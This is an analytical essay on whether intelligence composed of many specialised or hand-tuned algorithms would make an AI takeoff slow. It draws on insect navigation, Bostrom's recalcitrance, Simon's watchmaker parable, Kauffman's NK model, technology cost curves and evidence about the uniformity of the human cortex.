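# How the modular or hand-engineered structure of intelligence affects the speed of AI takeoff

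## The argument that many specialised algorithms mean a slow takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. A slow takeoff gives governments, companies and researchers time to notice problems and respond to them. The speed depends partly on how intelligence is built. If a human-level mind is one general learning method applied to everything, a better version of that method should improve the whole mind at once. If it is a large collection of special-purpose algorithms, people or AI systems may have to improve them one by one.

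In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014, last revised 2019), Brian Tomasik argues that takeoff should be slower if intelligence depends on many specialised algorithms. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that the mind contains a great deal of specific, inborn machinery. If Chomsky is right, Tomasik reasons, much of "general intelligence" resembles ordinary software, with masses of hard-coded detail, and each algorithm takes time and experiment to get right. He compares the work involved to developing Microsoft Office, which he believes took thousands of developers and is still far simpler than a mammal's brain.

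Tomasik stated this as a conditional. His wider case for a slow takeoff also relies on hardware limits and on the economist Robin Hanson's view that details matter more than architecture.

### Ants, bees and the case for specialised machinery

The view Tomasik borrowed comes from *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview by Yarden Katz (2012) in The Atlantic. In it Chomsky recommends the work of Randy Gallistel, a cognitive neuroscientist who thinks brain science has been looking for the wrong thing. Neuroscientists mostly expect learning to consist of connections that strengthen with repeated experience. Gallistel would start from the task an animal performs, work out what computation it requires, and only then search the brain for parts that could perform that computation. Chomsky similarly treats language as part of our genetic endowment, like the visual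 system. Chomsky concedes that few neuroscientists accept Gallistel's position.

Gallistel's favourite evidence comes from insects. The desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor* wanders across the sand until it finds a dead insect, then runs more or less straight home to a hole one millimetre wide, as much as 50 metres away. Gallistel (2000), in *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, describes an experiment in which Wehner and Srinivasan caught ants as they turned for home and carried them more than half a kilometre across the desert. The ants ran in the direction that would have led from the point of capture to the nest, accurate to a degree or two. They went slightly further than the original distance to the nest, stopped, and began to search for it.

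Landmarks can't explain this, since the ants had never seen the ground they were crossing. Gallistel explains it by path integration, in which the ant keeps a running sum of its own movements. A ship's navigator does the same when he counts half an hour at five knots to the northeast as 2.5 nautical miles in that direction and adds it to the total. The ant learns the way home in a single outing and doesn't improve with practice, so a theory of gradually strengthening connections explains this poorly.

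Honeybees also have to learn the sun's path across the sky, because they steer by the sun and its path varies with latitude and season. Dyer and Dickinson let incubator-raised bees forage only in the last four hours of daylight, then released them early on an overcast morning. A returning bee's dance shows the direction of food relative to the sun, so the experimenters could work out where the bees thought the sun was. The bees placed it in the east until about noon and then abruptly in the west. They could not have extrapolated this pattern from the afternoons they had seen. Gallistel concludes that bees inherit a rough template of the sun's daily path and that learning adjusts its parameters.

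No amount of refinement to the ant's running sum would improve the estimate of the sun's path. Tomasik's argument depends on mechanisms being separate in this way, each with its own details. Gallistel even says that a general-purpose learning mechanism makes no more sense than a general-purpose sense organ. He does allow that the mechanisms share some equipment, namely a way to store values and the basic operations of arithmetic. A better version of that equipment would presumably help every mechanism at once.

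Researchers disagree about how separate the parts of the mind are, even in insects. Wehner (2003) holds that the ant's navigational machinery evolved to solve particular problems. But as Dhein (2023) recounts, some researchers credit insects with a single map-like representation of their surroundings, while others think that parallel subroutines each produce an output and the brain pools the results. An ant's brain may also be a poor guide to a human one.

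Language, Chomsky's own subject, supports Tomasik's argument less well than the ants do. In Katz's interview, Chomsky suggests that the core of language appeared recently, perhaps within the last hundred thousand years, through a rewiring of the brain in a single person. He also thinks that it works in a computationally efficient way. So on his account language is specific and inborn, but it doesn't look much like the product of many small adjustments over a long time. If one modest change to an ape's brain made human thought possible, one could cite Chomsky just as fairly in favour of sudden jumps.

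### Four premises

Getting from "minds contain specialised machinery" to "takeoff will be slow" takes several steps, and Tomasik left some of them implicit. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Human-level intelligence has many specialised components.
2. Each component needs its own tuning, which means changing it, testing the result and keeping what works.
3. Tuning requires slow trials.
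4. Nothing removes that slowness once AI is capable.

If intelligence comes mostly from one learning method, an improvement to that method would improve every skill, so the number of skills would not slow takeoff. A shortage of chips might still slow it, but that is a separate argument.

The components could also be numerous without each needing separate attention. Natural selection shaped the liver, the eye and the ant's path integrator, and it didn't need a new method for each. An AI that became good at improving software might likewise improve all its own parts. Or it might not: in a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* raises the question whether an AI whose programming ability took off would see its physics and psychology modules improve too, or lag far behind. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from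 advanced AI.)

The argument also depends on an assumption about how fast trials can be run. If a system has 10,000 components and each needs 100 trials, it needs a million trials in total. Run one after another, these would take about 2,700 years at one a day, but about twelve days at one a second. The system's structure is the same in both cases, so the number of components alone isn't enough to predict how long the work will take.

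Even if the need for many specialised algorithms slows progress while people do the tuning, a slow takeoff requires progress to stay slow once AI does that work. Human-level AI can, by definition, do what the human engineers were doing, and many copies of it can work at high speed. Tomasik concedes that the speed and copiability of digital minds are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers. If those advantages remove the slowness, the argument from specialised algorithms explains why human-level AI took so long to arrive but implies nothing about the speed of progress afterwards.

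### Modular is one thing, hand-engineered another

The comparison with Microsoft Office runs two properties together. A system is modular if it consists of components with few links between them, so that one can change a component without upsetting the others. It is hand-engineered if people designed and adjusted it, as opposed to the system learning from data. All four combinations are possible:

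| | Hand-engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Modular** | An office suite in which programmers write the spreadsheet and the word processor as separate programs | A speech translator that chains three separately trained networks: one recognises speech, one translates text, one produces a voice |
| **Not modular** | An old payroll program whose routines all alter the same shared data, so that a fix in one place breaks something in another | DeepMind's Atari player, a single program that learned dozens of video games from the pixels on the screen |

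Joanna Bryson proposed a design method that combines hand design with learning. People lay out the modules, and each module then learns within its own narrow task. She reasoned that learning is a kind of search, which an agent with limited resources can manage only if it is tightly focused.

Gallistel's insects don't fit the table neatly. Their modules are inborn, but no person designed them, and the bee's template still sets its own parameters from experience. This exposes a gap in Tomasik's reasoning. Even if genes hard-code a mechanism, programmers will have to do the same only if no automatic process can produce such mechanisms for AI, as evolution did for the ant.

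### A late arrival is not a slow takeoff

The need to hand-tune many algorithms could slow progress before human-level AI or during the takeoff that follows. If human-level AI requires 10,000 hand-tuned algorithms and 200 teams each finish one per year, reaching it takes fifty years. If further progress then requires only more chips, takeoff might last six months. With a thousand teams, human-level AI would take only ten years to reach, but takeoff would still last six months.

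Tomasik doesn't separate progress up to human-level AI from takeoff beyond it, and at one point he describes a slow takeoff *to* the human level as already under way. He expects the step from human-level AI to something much smarter than all of humanity combined to take years if not decades, but he attributes this to the scale of the improvements and the limits of hardware, not to specialised algorithms. The closest he gets to the argument is a remark about "seed AI", a starting program that would improve itself into a superintelligence. He thinks that settings which work early in such a program's development would probably fail later, so every stage would need substantial tuning. If that remains true above the human level, the tuning would slow takeoff too, but the remark seems to me too brief to support the whole argument.

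Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, estimates the time from the first superhuman coder to wildly superhuman ability, and leaves the arrival of that coder to a separate forecast. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff from AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He separately estimates the time from there to superintelligence, with a best guess of under a year unless humanity chooses to go slower. A burden that delays the last few human skills lengthens takeoff by Davidson's definition, but if takeoff is measured from human level, it lengthens only the period before takeoff.

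### Recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for the speed of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his central relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve at a given point. Bostrom's categories are more extreme than the ones above. His fast takeoff takes minutes to days, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, and his moderate takeoff falls in between. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

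The need for tuning is a form of recalcitrance. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 trials a year and each point of improvement, on some scale of ability, takes 2,000 trials. The system gains 5 points a year, so if superintelligence lies 100 points above human level, takeoff lasts 20 years. If AI runs the trials and completes 40 times as many each year, takeoff lasts six months. If each point also takes ten times as many trials, because the remaining flaws are harder to find, takeoff lasts five years.

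(The single scale is a convenience, and MIRI, in defending Bostrom, treats it as no more than a toy model. For a mind with many components it also assumes away part of the dispute, which is whether the various skills would rise together.)

Tomasik wrote the usual case for an explosion in similar terms. While human engineers of constant ability do the work, the intelligence of AI systems, *I*, grows linearly, so d*I*/d*t* = *c*. Once AI systems design themselves, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and growth becomes exponential. He doubted the second equation because the problems might get harder or the systems "fiendishly complicated" as intelligence rises. Bostrom's relation makes this worry precise. If optimisation power and recalcitrance both grow in proportion to *I*, they cancel, and growth is linear again however intelligent the AI becomes. That would rule out an explosion, but it wouldn't guarantee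 a takeoff of decades, because linear growth could still be fast.

Which of the two grows faster therefore matters more than how large the burden is at human level. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a related modern quantity, *r*, which is above 1 if software progress speeds itself up. The median estimate is 1.2, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so *r* could be above or below 1.

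Optimisation power may also take a while to start compounding. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Grace uses Google to illustrate how far off that point can be. If Google's staff spend about 0.5 percent of their hours on searches, making search 10 percent faster would speed up the company's own work by 0.05 percent.

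### An algorithm that does the tuning

Tomasik himself raised the main objection to his argument, which is that there might be a simple meta-algorithm (a procedure for improving other procedures) that an AI could use to bootstrap itself to the point of fine-tuning all its own details. The specialised algorithms would still exist, but people wouldn't have to write them.

The idea dates back to the start of the field. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the imitation game, first considered writing the program for an adult mind by hand. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day might do it in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 person-years of work, which a staff of the size Tomasik ascribes to Office would finish in about a year. Such a project takes long because of the failed trials, which Turing's estimate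 leaves out.

Turing preferred to build a child machine and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would have only a small program to write. This is nearly the opposite of Chomsky's picture. It would still require tuning, because Turing expected the first child machine to be a poor one, and proposed to teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. But the experimenter would be tuning one small program, and the machine would learn the rest through education.

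Tomasik guessed in reply that any elegant solution of this kind would require a huge amount of computation, since evolution used immense computing power over millions of years to fine-tune the human brain. But evolution is a doubtful guide to the amount required. Turing had already pointed out that an experimenter isn't confined to random mutations, and that someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Tomasik himself notes elsewhere in the essay that most selection pressure in mammals went into traits other than intelligence. The computation evolution used was enough to produce human intelligence, but a deliberate search might need far less.

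The reply also implies that, if computation limits the meta-algorithm, the speed of takeoff depends on the supply of chips and the efficiency of the search. The number of specialised parts then matters only through the computation it adds. Much of that computation may be needed before AI reaches human level, and it slows takeoff only if each further step requires another search on a similar scale.

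## How the work of tuning grows with the number of parts and the links between them

The number of trials that one more component adds depends mainly on coupling, the degree to which changing one component alters what works best in the others. Suppose an engineer is tuning a machine with five dials, each with ten settings. If the dials don't affect one another, she can tune them one at a time, trying all ten settings of each and keeping the best, and finish after 50 trials. If the best setting of each dial depends on all the others, she has to try all 100,000 combinations. A sixth dial raises the total to 60 trials in the first case and a million in the second.

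Tuning *N* independent components takes *N* × *k* trials if each needs *k* trials, while *N* fully coupled components with *k* settings each have *k*ᴺ combinations.

Extra engineers also help more when the dials are independent. Five engineers with one dial each finish in the time it takes to run ten trials, and so do ten thousand engineers with ten thousand dials. When the dials are fully coupled, each added dial multiplies the number of engineers needed to finish in the same time by ten.

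In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), an economist and one of the founders of AI research, imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly can expect to go through half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, which is fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 altogether, because the clicks let him test each dial separately. For a mind made of many algorithms, the equivalent would be a test that scores one algorithm separately from the rest.

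### The two watchmakers

Simon's better-known illustration is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he has to start over whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current assembly.

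Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora needs ten parts in a row, which he manages nine times out of ten. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but a call costs him about five parts' work, against about a hundred for Tempus. Putting these ratios together, Simon calculated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long. (On his own assumptions the figure is nearer two thousand, because he charged Hora five parts' work for every attempt, and most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten. He told his readers not to take the number seriously anyway.)

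Simon's watchmakers already know how to build a watch, whereas tuning is a search for a better design. Simon thought that stable sub-assemblies speed up search too. A person solving a problem can build on any partial result they recognise as progress, just as the watchmaker Hora can build on a finished sub-assembly. In evolution, sub-assemblies can form in many places at once, so the time depends on the number of levels in the hierarchy. If systems are built up in groups of ten, one with a thousand parts has three levels and one with a million has six, so the larger system takes about twice as long.

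Simon also argued that most complex systems in nature should have stable intermediate stages, because systems with such stages evolve much faster. The parts of these systems should interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems, a property he called near-decomposability. If evolution assembled the mind from many mechanisms, Simon's reasoning suggests that most of them can be improved separately. This counts against the argument that takeoff will be slow because intelligence consists of specialised algorithms. However, it is only a plausibility argument, and weak links between subsystems still matter in the long run.

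### Why step-by-step search gets stuck

Most designs fall between full independence and full coupling. The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model to study such designs. In the model, a design has *N* parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. For each part, the model assigns every combination of those states a random contribution between 0 and 1, and the design's score is the average of its parts' contributions. A searcher changes one part at a time, keeps any change that raises the score, and stops when no single change would raise it.

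Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, give an example with three parts, each of which depends on the other two. A search that changes one part at a time can start at the design 011, which scores 0.53, and switch the first part to reach 111, which scores 0.70. It stops there because changing any one part of 111 lowers the score. The design 100 scores 0.83, but reaching it from 111 requires switching the second and third parts together. Switching only the second lowers the score to 0.40, and switching only the third lowers it to 0.63.

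With *K* = 0 such traps can't occur, because each part has a better state whatever the others are doing. The searcher always reaches the best design, after *N*/2 changes on average. At the opposite extreme, *K* = *N* − 1, every part affects every other. The average number of dead ends is then 2ᴺ/(*N* + 1), or about 50,000 for a design of 20 parts (Altenberg, 1997, *NK Fitness Landscapes*). Each successful change also halves the share of further changes that would help, so the next one takes about twice as long to find.

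Kauffman and Weinberger ran 100 searches for each of many values of *N* and *K*. With 96 parts, each linked to its nearest neighbours, they found the following. (A random design scores about 0.5.)

| Other parts that affect each part (*K*) | Average score where the search stops | Average number of changes before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 49 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 28 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 19 |
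| 48 | 0.61 | 9 |
| All | 0.58 | 5 |

A little coupling helps here, since it gives the searcher more combinations to choose from. Heavy coupling ends the search early on a mediocre design. The number of parts hardly matters if *K* stays small. With *K* = 2, the average final score is 0.70 for 8 parts and 0.71 for 96. The final scores fall towards those of random designs only when *K* grows along with *N*. Kauffman called this decline the complexity catastrophe. The best possible design doesn't seem to get worse as *N* grows, but the searcher doesn't reach it.

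The pattern of the links matters too. If each part interacts only with its neighbours in a row, and one knows what each part contributes, Altenberg reports that an algorithm can find the best design in roughly 2ᴷ × *N* steps, which grows only in proportion to *N* for a given *K*. If the links run between random parts, the problem is NP-complete from *K* = 2 upwards, so no known method is sure to solve large cases in a reasonable time.

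The NK model probably exaggerates how hard it is to tune a system with many linked parts. In the model, when one part changes, every contribution it affects gets a new random value, as if nothing the engineer had learned about the old version applied to the new one. *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (Solow, Burnetas and colleagues, 1999) also showed that the catastrophe follows from the model's mathematical assumptions and isn't an inevitable result of evolution.

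### Drawing the boundaries in the wrong place

Engineers can also make coupling worse by misjudging which parts depend on each other. When Intel developed its Itanium chip in the 1990s, as many as 500 people worked on it in separate groups, each responsible for one module. The modules turned out to be too big to fit together on a chip that Intel could make economically. Later, the engineers made slight design changes to speed up slow signals, but many of these changes upset the timing elsewhere, and other groups had to rework their modules.

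*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) uses this case to introduce a simulation of what happens when designers divide a system wrongly. The system consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions, scored much as in the NK model. The decisions fall into five groups of six, with strong links inside the groups and few between them, but the designers don't know this. They divide the decisions into some number of equal modules and assign a team to each. In every period, each team considers reversing one of its decisions and does so if its own module would score better.

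With the correct five modules, the average score reached 0.680 after 100 periods. A single team handling all 30 decisions reached 0.663 in that time. It was slower because it made one trial per period while the five teams made five, but it kept improving and reached 0.685 by period 1,000. With 30 modules of one decision each, the score stopped rising after about ten periods and then fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Thirty trials ran at once, but each team judged a change by its own module and ignored the damage to its neighbours, who then made changes in response.

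Ethiraj and Levinthal found that designs with three or six modules did about as well as designs with the correct number, five. Larger errors mattered more. Too many modules did lasting harm to performance, while too few mostly slowed improvement. When teams made no trials of their own and only copied better modules from other firms, too few modules was the worse mistake. When teams combined copying with trials, too many was again worse.

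*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) lists three purposes of modular design: making complexity manageable, enabling parallel work, and allowing for future uncertainty. In the simulation, parallel work helps only if the module boundaries roughly match the real links between parts. If an AI hands out its components to thousands of copies of itself for tuning and the copies misjudge those boundaries, running more copies could leave the whole system no better.

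### A formula for the cost of coupling

The NK model shows where a search stops, but estimating how long a takeoff would last requires knowing how fast improvement happens. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces a line of models of the speed of improvement to Muth (1986), who pictured shop-floor workers searching at random for better techniques. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) simplified a later version with many components enough to solve it mathematically.

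In their model, a technology has *n* components, each with a cost, and the total cost is the sum. To try to improve the technology, engineers pick a component at random and replace it with a new version, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. If the combined cost of all these components falls, the engineers keep the change. Otherwise they go back to the old version.

The simplest case is a single component whose cost, *c*, lies between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps it only if it is lower than *c*. This happens with probability *c* and lowers the cost to *c*/2 on average, so the expected fall per attempt is *c*²/2. As the cost falls, successes become rarer and each one saves less. The cost therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts. Each halving of the cost requires doubling the total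 number of attempts.

If every change affects *d* components, including the one the engineer meant to change, an attempt succeeds only if the *d* new costs add up to less than the *d* old ones. Once the old costs have all halved, the chance of success is 2ᵈ times smaller, a factor of two for each affected component. The expected fall per attempt is then proportional to *c*ᵈ⁺¹ instead of *c*², and the cost falls in proportion to *t* to the power −1/*d*.

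The general result is:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd∗))

γ measures how hard it is to improve one component. At γ = 1, new versions that cost less than half the present amount are half as common as versions that cost less than the present amount. At γ = 2, they are a quarter as common. *d*∗ measures coupling. If every component affects the same number of components, *d*∗ equals *d*. If the numbers differ, each component has a smallest cluster of changes through which it can improve, and *d*∗ is the size of the largest of these clusters.

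With γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice the attempts if *d*∗ = 1 and 2⁵ = 32 times the attempts if *d*∗ = 5. The gap widens with every further halving. For a technology that has already had 1,000 attempts and has settled into this pattern, the totals are:

| *d*∗ | Attempts to reach half the cost | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 64,000 | 512,000 |
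| 5 | 32,000 | about 1 million | about 33 million |

The number of components, *n*, affects the starting point but doesn't appear in the exponent. Each attempt reaches only one cluster, so in McNerney and colleagues' solution, a technology with twice as many components and the same coupling needs about twice as many attempts to cut its cost by a given proportion. Twice as many engineers could make up for that if they worked on clusters that didn't overlap.

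A single component linked to several others can slow the improvement of a whole technology. Suppose a product has a hundred components, and engineers can change ninety-nine of them freely, but any change to the hundredth disturbs four others. The ninety-nine soon become cheap, the hundredth comes to account for most of the cost, and in the long run the product improves as slowly as if *d*∗ were 5 throughout. It also improves in jumps, because successful changes to the hundredth component come far apart.

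This makes Bostrom's idea of recalcitrance somewhat more concrete. In the model, recalcitrance rises steadily as the technology improves, and it rises faster when the coupling is stronger. But the number of attempts may also be rising. If the number doubles every year and γ = 1, the cost halves every year at *d*∗ = 1 and every five years at *d*∗ = 5. If AI researchers made the number double every month, the cost would halve every month at *d*∗ = 1 and every five months at *d*∗ = 5. So even strong coupling doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

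### How well the formula fits

Engineers have long observed that the cost of a product tends to fall as a power of the number produced. Typically, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent, so halving the cost takes roughly eight times the production. This matches the formula if γ*d*∗ is about 3. But γ is hard to measure separately, so it is hard to tell whether that figure comes from easy components with a lot of coupling or difficult ones with little. Production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts. McNerney and colleagues proposed a proper test, comparing maps of the links inside real products with how fast those products had improved, but they didn't carry it out.

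Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found only one such map for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew. Engineers have to conduct long interviews to draw up a map, which may be impossible for a product designed thirty years ago. So the researchers instead took about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 fields and counted six words that often signal trouble between components, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners and superconductors the lowest.

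The fields improved by 3 to 65 percent a year, and those with fewer trouble words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the number of trouble words was 0.56, and the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was 0.002. In twenty random selections of 14 fields, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for a little under a third of the variation between fields. Some of the rest may be noise, since counting words is a crude way to measure coupling. The correlation fits the model, but it is much stronger evidence that coupling slows improvement than it is for the exact exponent.

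There are further reasons to be cautious about applying the formula to intelligence. The model adds up the costs of components, but a mind's abilities may not add up that way. If a task depends on perception, memory and planning, one bad component can spoil the result however good the others are. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* objects that none of these models includes the exchange of ideas between science and technology. The model's attempts at improvement are also random. As McNerney and colleagues acknowledge, an intelligent designer who learns from past attempts should do better, and engineers often improve a technology by rearranging the links, which the model holds fixed.

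How freely they can do that depends partly on physics. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that process large amounts of power. Chip designers can electrically isolate components from one another because the signals carry little power. Designers of high-power machines have to match components to one another to avoid waste, and they also have to manage heat and other side effects.

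### Trials that have to wait for one another

In the earlier example, 10,000 components need 100 trials each, which makes a million trials. A single tester running one trial a day would take about 2,700 years to finish them. With one tester per component, they would take 100 days. If the trials on each component were also independent, as in a comparison of 100 settings chosen in advance, a million testers could finish in a day. Usually they aren't independent, because the result of one trial helps the tester choose the next.

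Now suppose that nobody can start on a component until the one before it is final, perhaps because each processes the output of the last. The trials then form a single chain a million long, and the work takes 2,700 years however many testers there are. In general, the calendar time is at least the time per trial multiplied by whichever is larger:

- the total number of trials divided by the number of testers
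- the longest chain of trials that must run one after another

(Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for the limits of parallel computing, rests on the same idea.)

In the earlier case with one tester for each of the 10,000 components, the work takes 100 days. It still takes 100 days with ten times as many components and ten times as many testers. If each trial takes ten days instead of one, the work takes 1,000 days, and hiring more testers won't shorten it. Coupling raises the total number of trials. It can also increase the number that must be run one after another, because two testers can't usefully work at the same time on components that affect each other.

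A large number of specialised algorithms is therefore weak evidence for a slow takeoff unless the algorithms also depend on one another, or the trials are slow and have to run in sequence. Fifty fully coupled components with two settings each have about 10¹⁵ combinations, a billion times the number of trials needed to tune the 10,000 separate components. A designer who accepts a good combination could stop long before trying them all, but might then be left with a design that no single change would improve, like the searchers in the NK model.

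## Whether the human brain is one learning algorithm or many specialised ones

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, so it is the obvious place to check whether such intelligence needs many specialised components. Much of the dispute concerns the cerebral cortex, a folded sheet a few millimetres thick that covers most of the brain and does much of the work of seeing, speaking and planning. Different areas of the cortex do different jobs. One at the back handles vision, one on each side handles hearing, and a strip across the top controls movement. These areas might run different algorithms, or the same algorithm on different inputs.

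### One circuit, repeated

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex work in the same way. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex", as quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. He thought the cortex consists of many copies of one small processing unit, the column. What an area does would then depend on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go, and understanding how one column operates would explain a great deal about all of them.

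Mountcastle relied partly on cell counts. According to *The life of the cortical column*, anatomists had counted the neurons in narrow samples through the depth of the cortex and found about 110 in each, almost everywhere. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, where similar samples held about 270. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that more recent work hasn't supported the idea of a uniform column. In monkeys, for example, one common kind of neuron has small, sparsely branched receiving fibres in the primary visual cortex and progressively more elaborate ones in the visual areas further forward.

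A related weakness is that the standard wiring diagram of the repeated circuit comes from the primary visual cortex. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, describe this area as perhaps the most extreme of all, with very dense cells in very distinct layers. They think areas that look so different from it are unlikely to have the same connections. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, which defends a single circuit, covers only the sensory areas, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex computes differently.

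In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues compared eight areas of the human cortex by checking which genes were active in more than 1.1 million individual cells. They found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight areas, but the proportions varied a lot. One class made up about 3 percent of the excitatory neurons in one area and 30 percent in another. The primary visual cortex also had several types of neuron that the other areas lacked.

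These differences are compatible with a common learning algorithm, since an engineer can use the same algorithm in networks of different sizes and layouts. But if each area needs its own layout, someone building an artificial cortex might have to find many layouts. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that small-brained mammals have about 10 to 15 cortical areas and that humans may have nearly 200.

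Some of the borders between cortical areas form before birth. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, which covers more than 18 million cells from fetal brains, reports a sharp boundary between the primary and secondary visual cortex by the twentieth week of pregnancy, long before the eyes have seen anything. Genes therefore seem to set at least this boundary in advance, but most of the other areas in the fetal brains shaded gradually into one another.

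### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

A more direct test is to give one area another area's input. Ferrets are born with an immature visual system, so a surgeon can redirect the nerve fibres from a newborn's eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the auditory cortex of such ferrets contains a map of visual space, where there would normally be a map of sound frequencies. Frequencies form a line from low to high, whereas an image has two dimensions, so the tissue had organised itself quite differently.

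Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether the ferrets could use this map to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, then trained the animals to go left when the normal half received a light and right when they heard a sound. Next, they showed a light to the rewired half alone. A ferret that took the light for a sound would have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also tell striped patterns apart using the rewired pathway, although they needed coarser stripes than normal ferrets.

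This is good evidence that vision and hearing can share a learning mechanism, but the wiring wasn't completely flexible. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) found that rewiring changed the links between the two halves of the cortex but not those from the thalamus to the cortex. After the ferret experiment, Sur told reporters that other areas could replace a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000). Seeing and hearing are also fairly similar tasks, because both involve finding patterns in a stream of signals, and the experiment didn't test whether auditory cortex could learn less similar tasks, such as planning a hunt or deciding what is worth eating.

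Studies of blind people provide evidence about a wider range of tasks. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported in 1996 that reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex of blind people. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken sentences in people blind from birth. If the visual cortex can learn to process language, language can't depend on a kind of tissue that exists only in the usual language areas. It could still depend on inborn connections that carry the right signals to the right place.

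### A small genome and a recent ancestor

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the strongest claim for a common algorithm. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and has about 100 million repeating units. He thinks the cortex is the main source of human intelligence, and he bases a forecast of very sudden AI progress on this view.

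For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes adds that the whole brain's design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds at most two bits, and the total is less than 800 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Most of what an adult knows must come from learning.

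But a genome of this size still leaves room for a lot of specialised machinery. Only about a tenth of it shows signs that natural selection has preserved it, and much of that tenth is for building other organs. Even if just 20 megabytes describe the brain, that is enough for 2,000 algorithms of ten kilobytes each, or about 250 lines of code apiece. Tomasik calls our DNA immensely complex, the product of billions of years of evolutionary experiments, and doubts that engineers could make enough measurements to match it in a short time. The genome's size doesn't limit how many trials evolution took to produce it.

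The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about 6 million years ago, or perhaps 250,000 generations, which limits how much of that recipe can be new. In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023) compared a patch of cortex involved in language in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. They matched 57 cell types across all five species. The proportions and arrangement of the cells were very similar in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, and only a few hundred genes had activity patterns specific to humans.

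A few hundred genes can still matter a great deal, especially since many of these affect the connections between neurons. But it is hard to see how evolution could have designed thousands of new human algorithms from scratch in that time. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that our ancestors' brains also grew, to about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, while keeping roughly the same structure.

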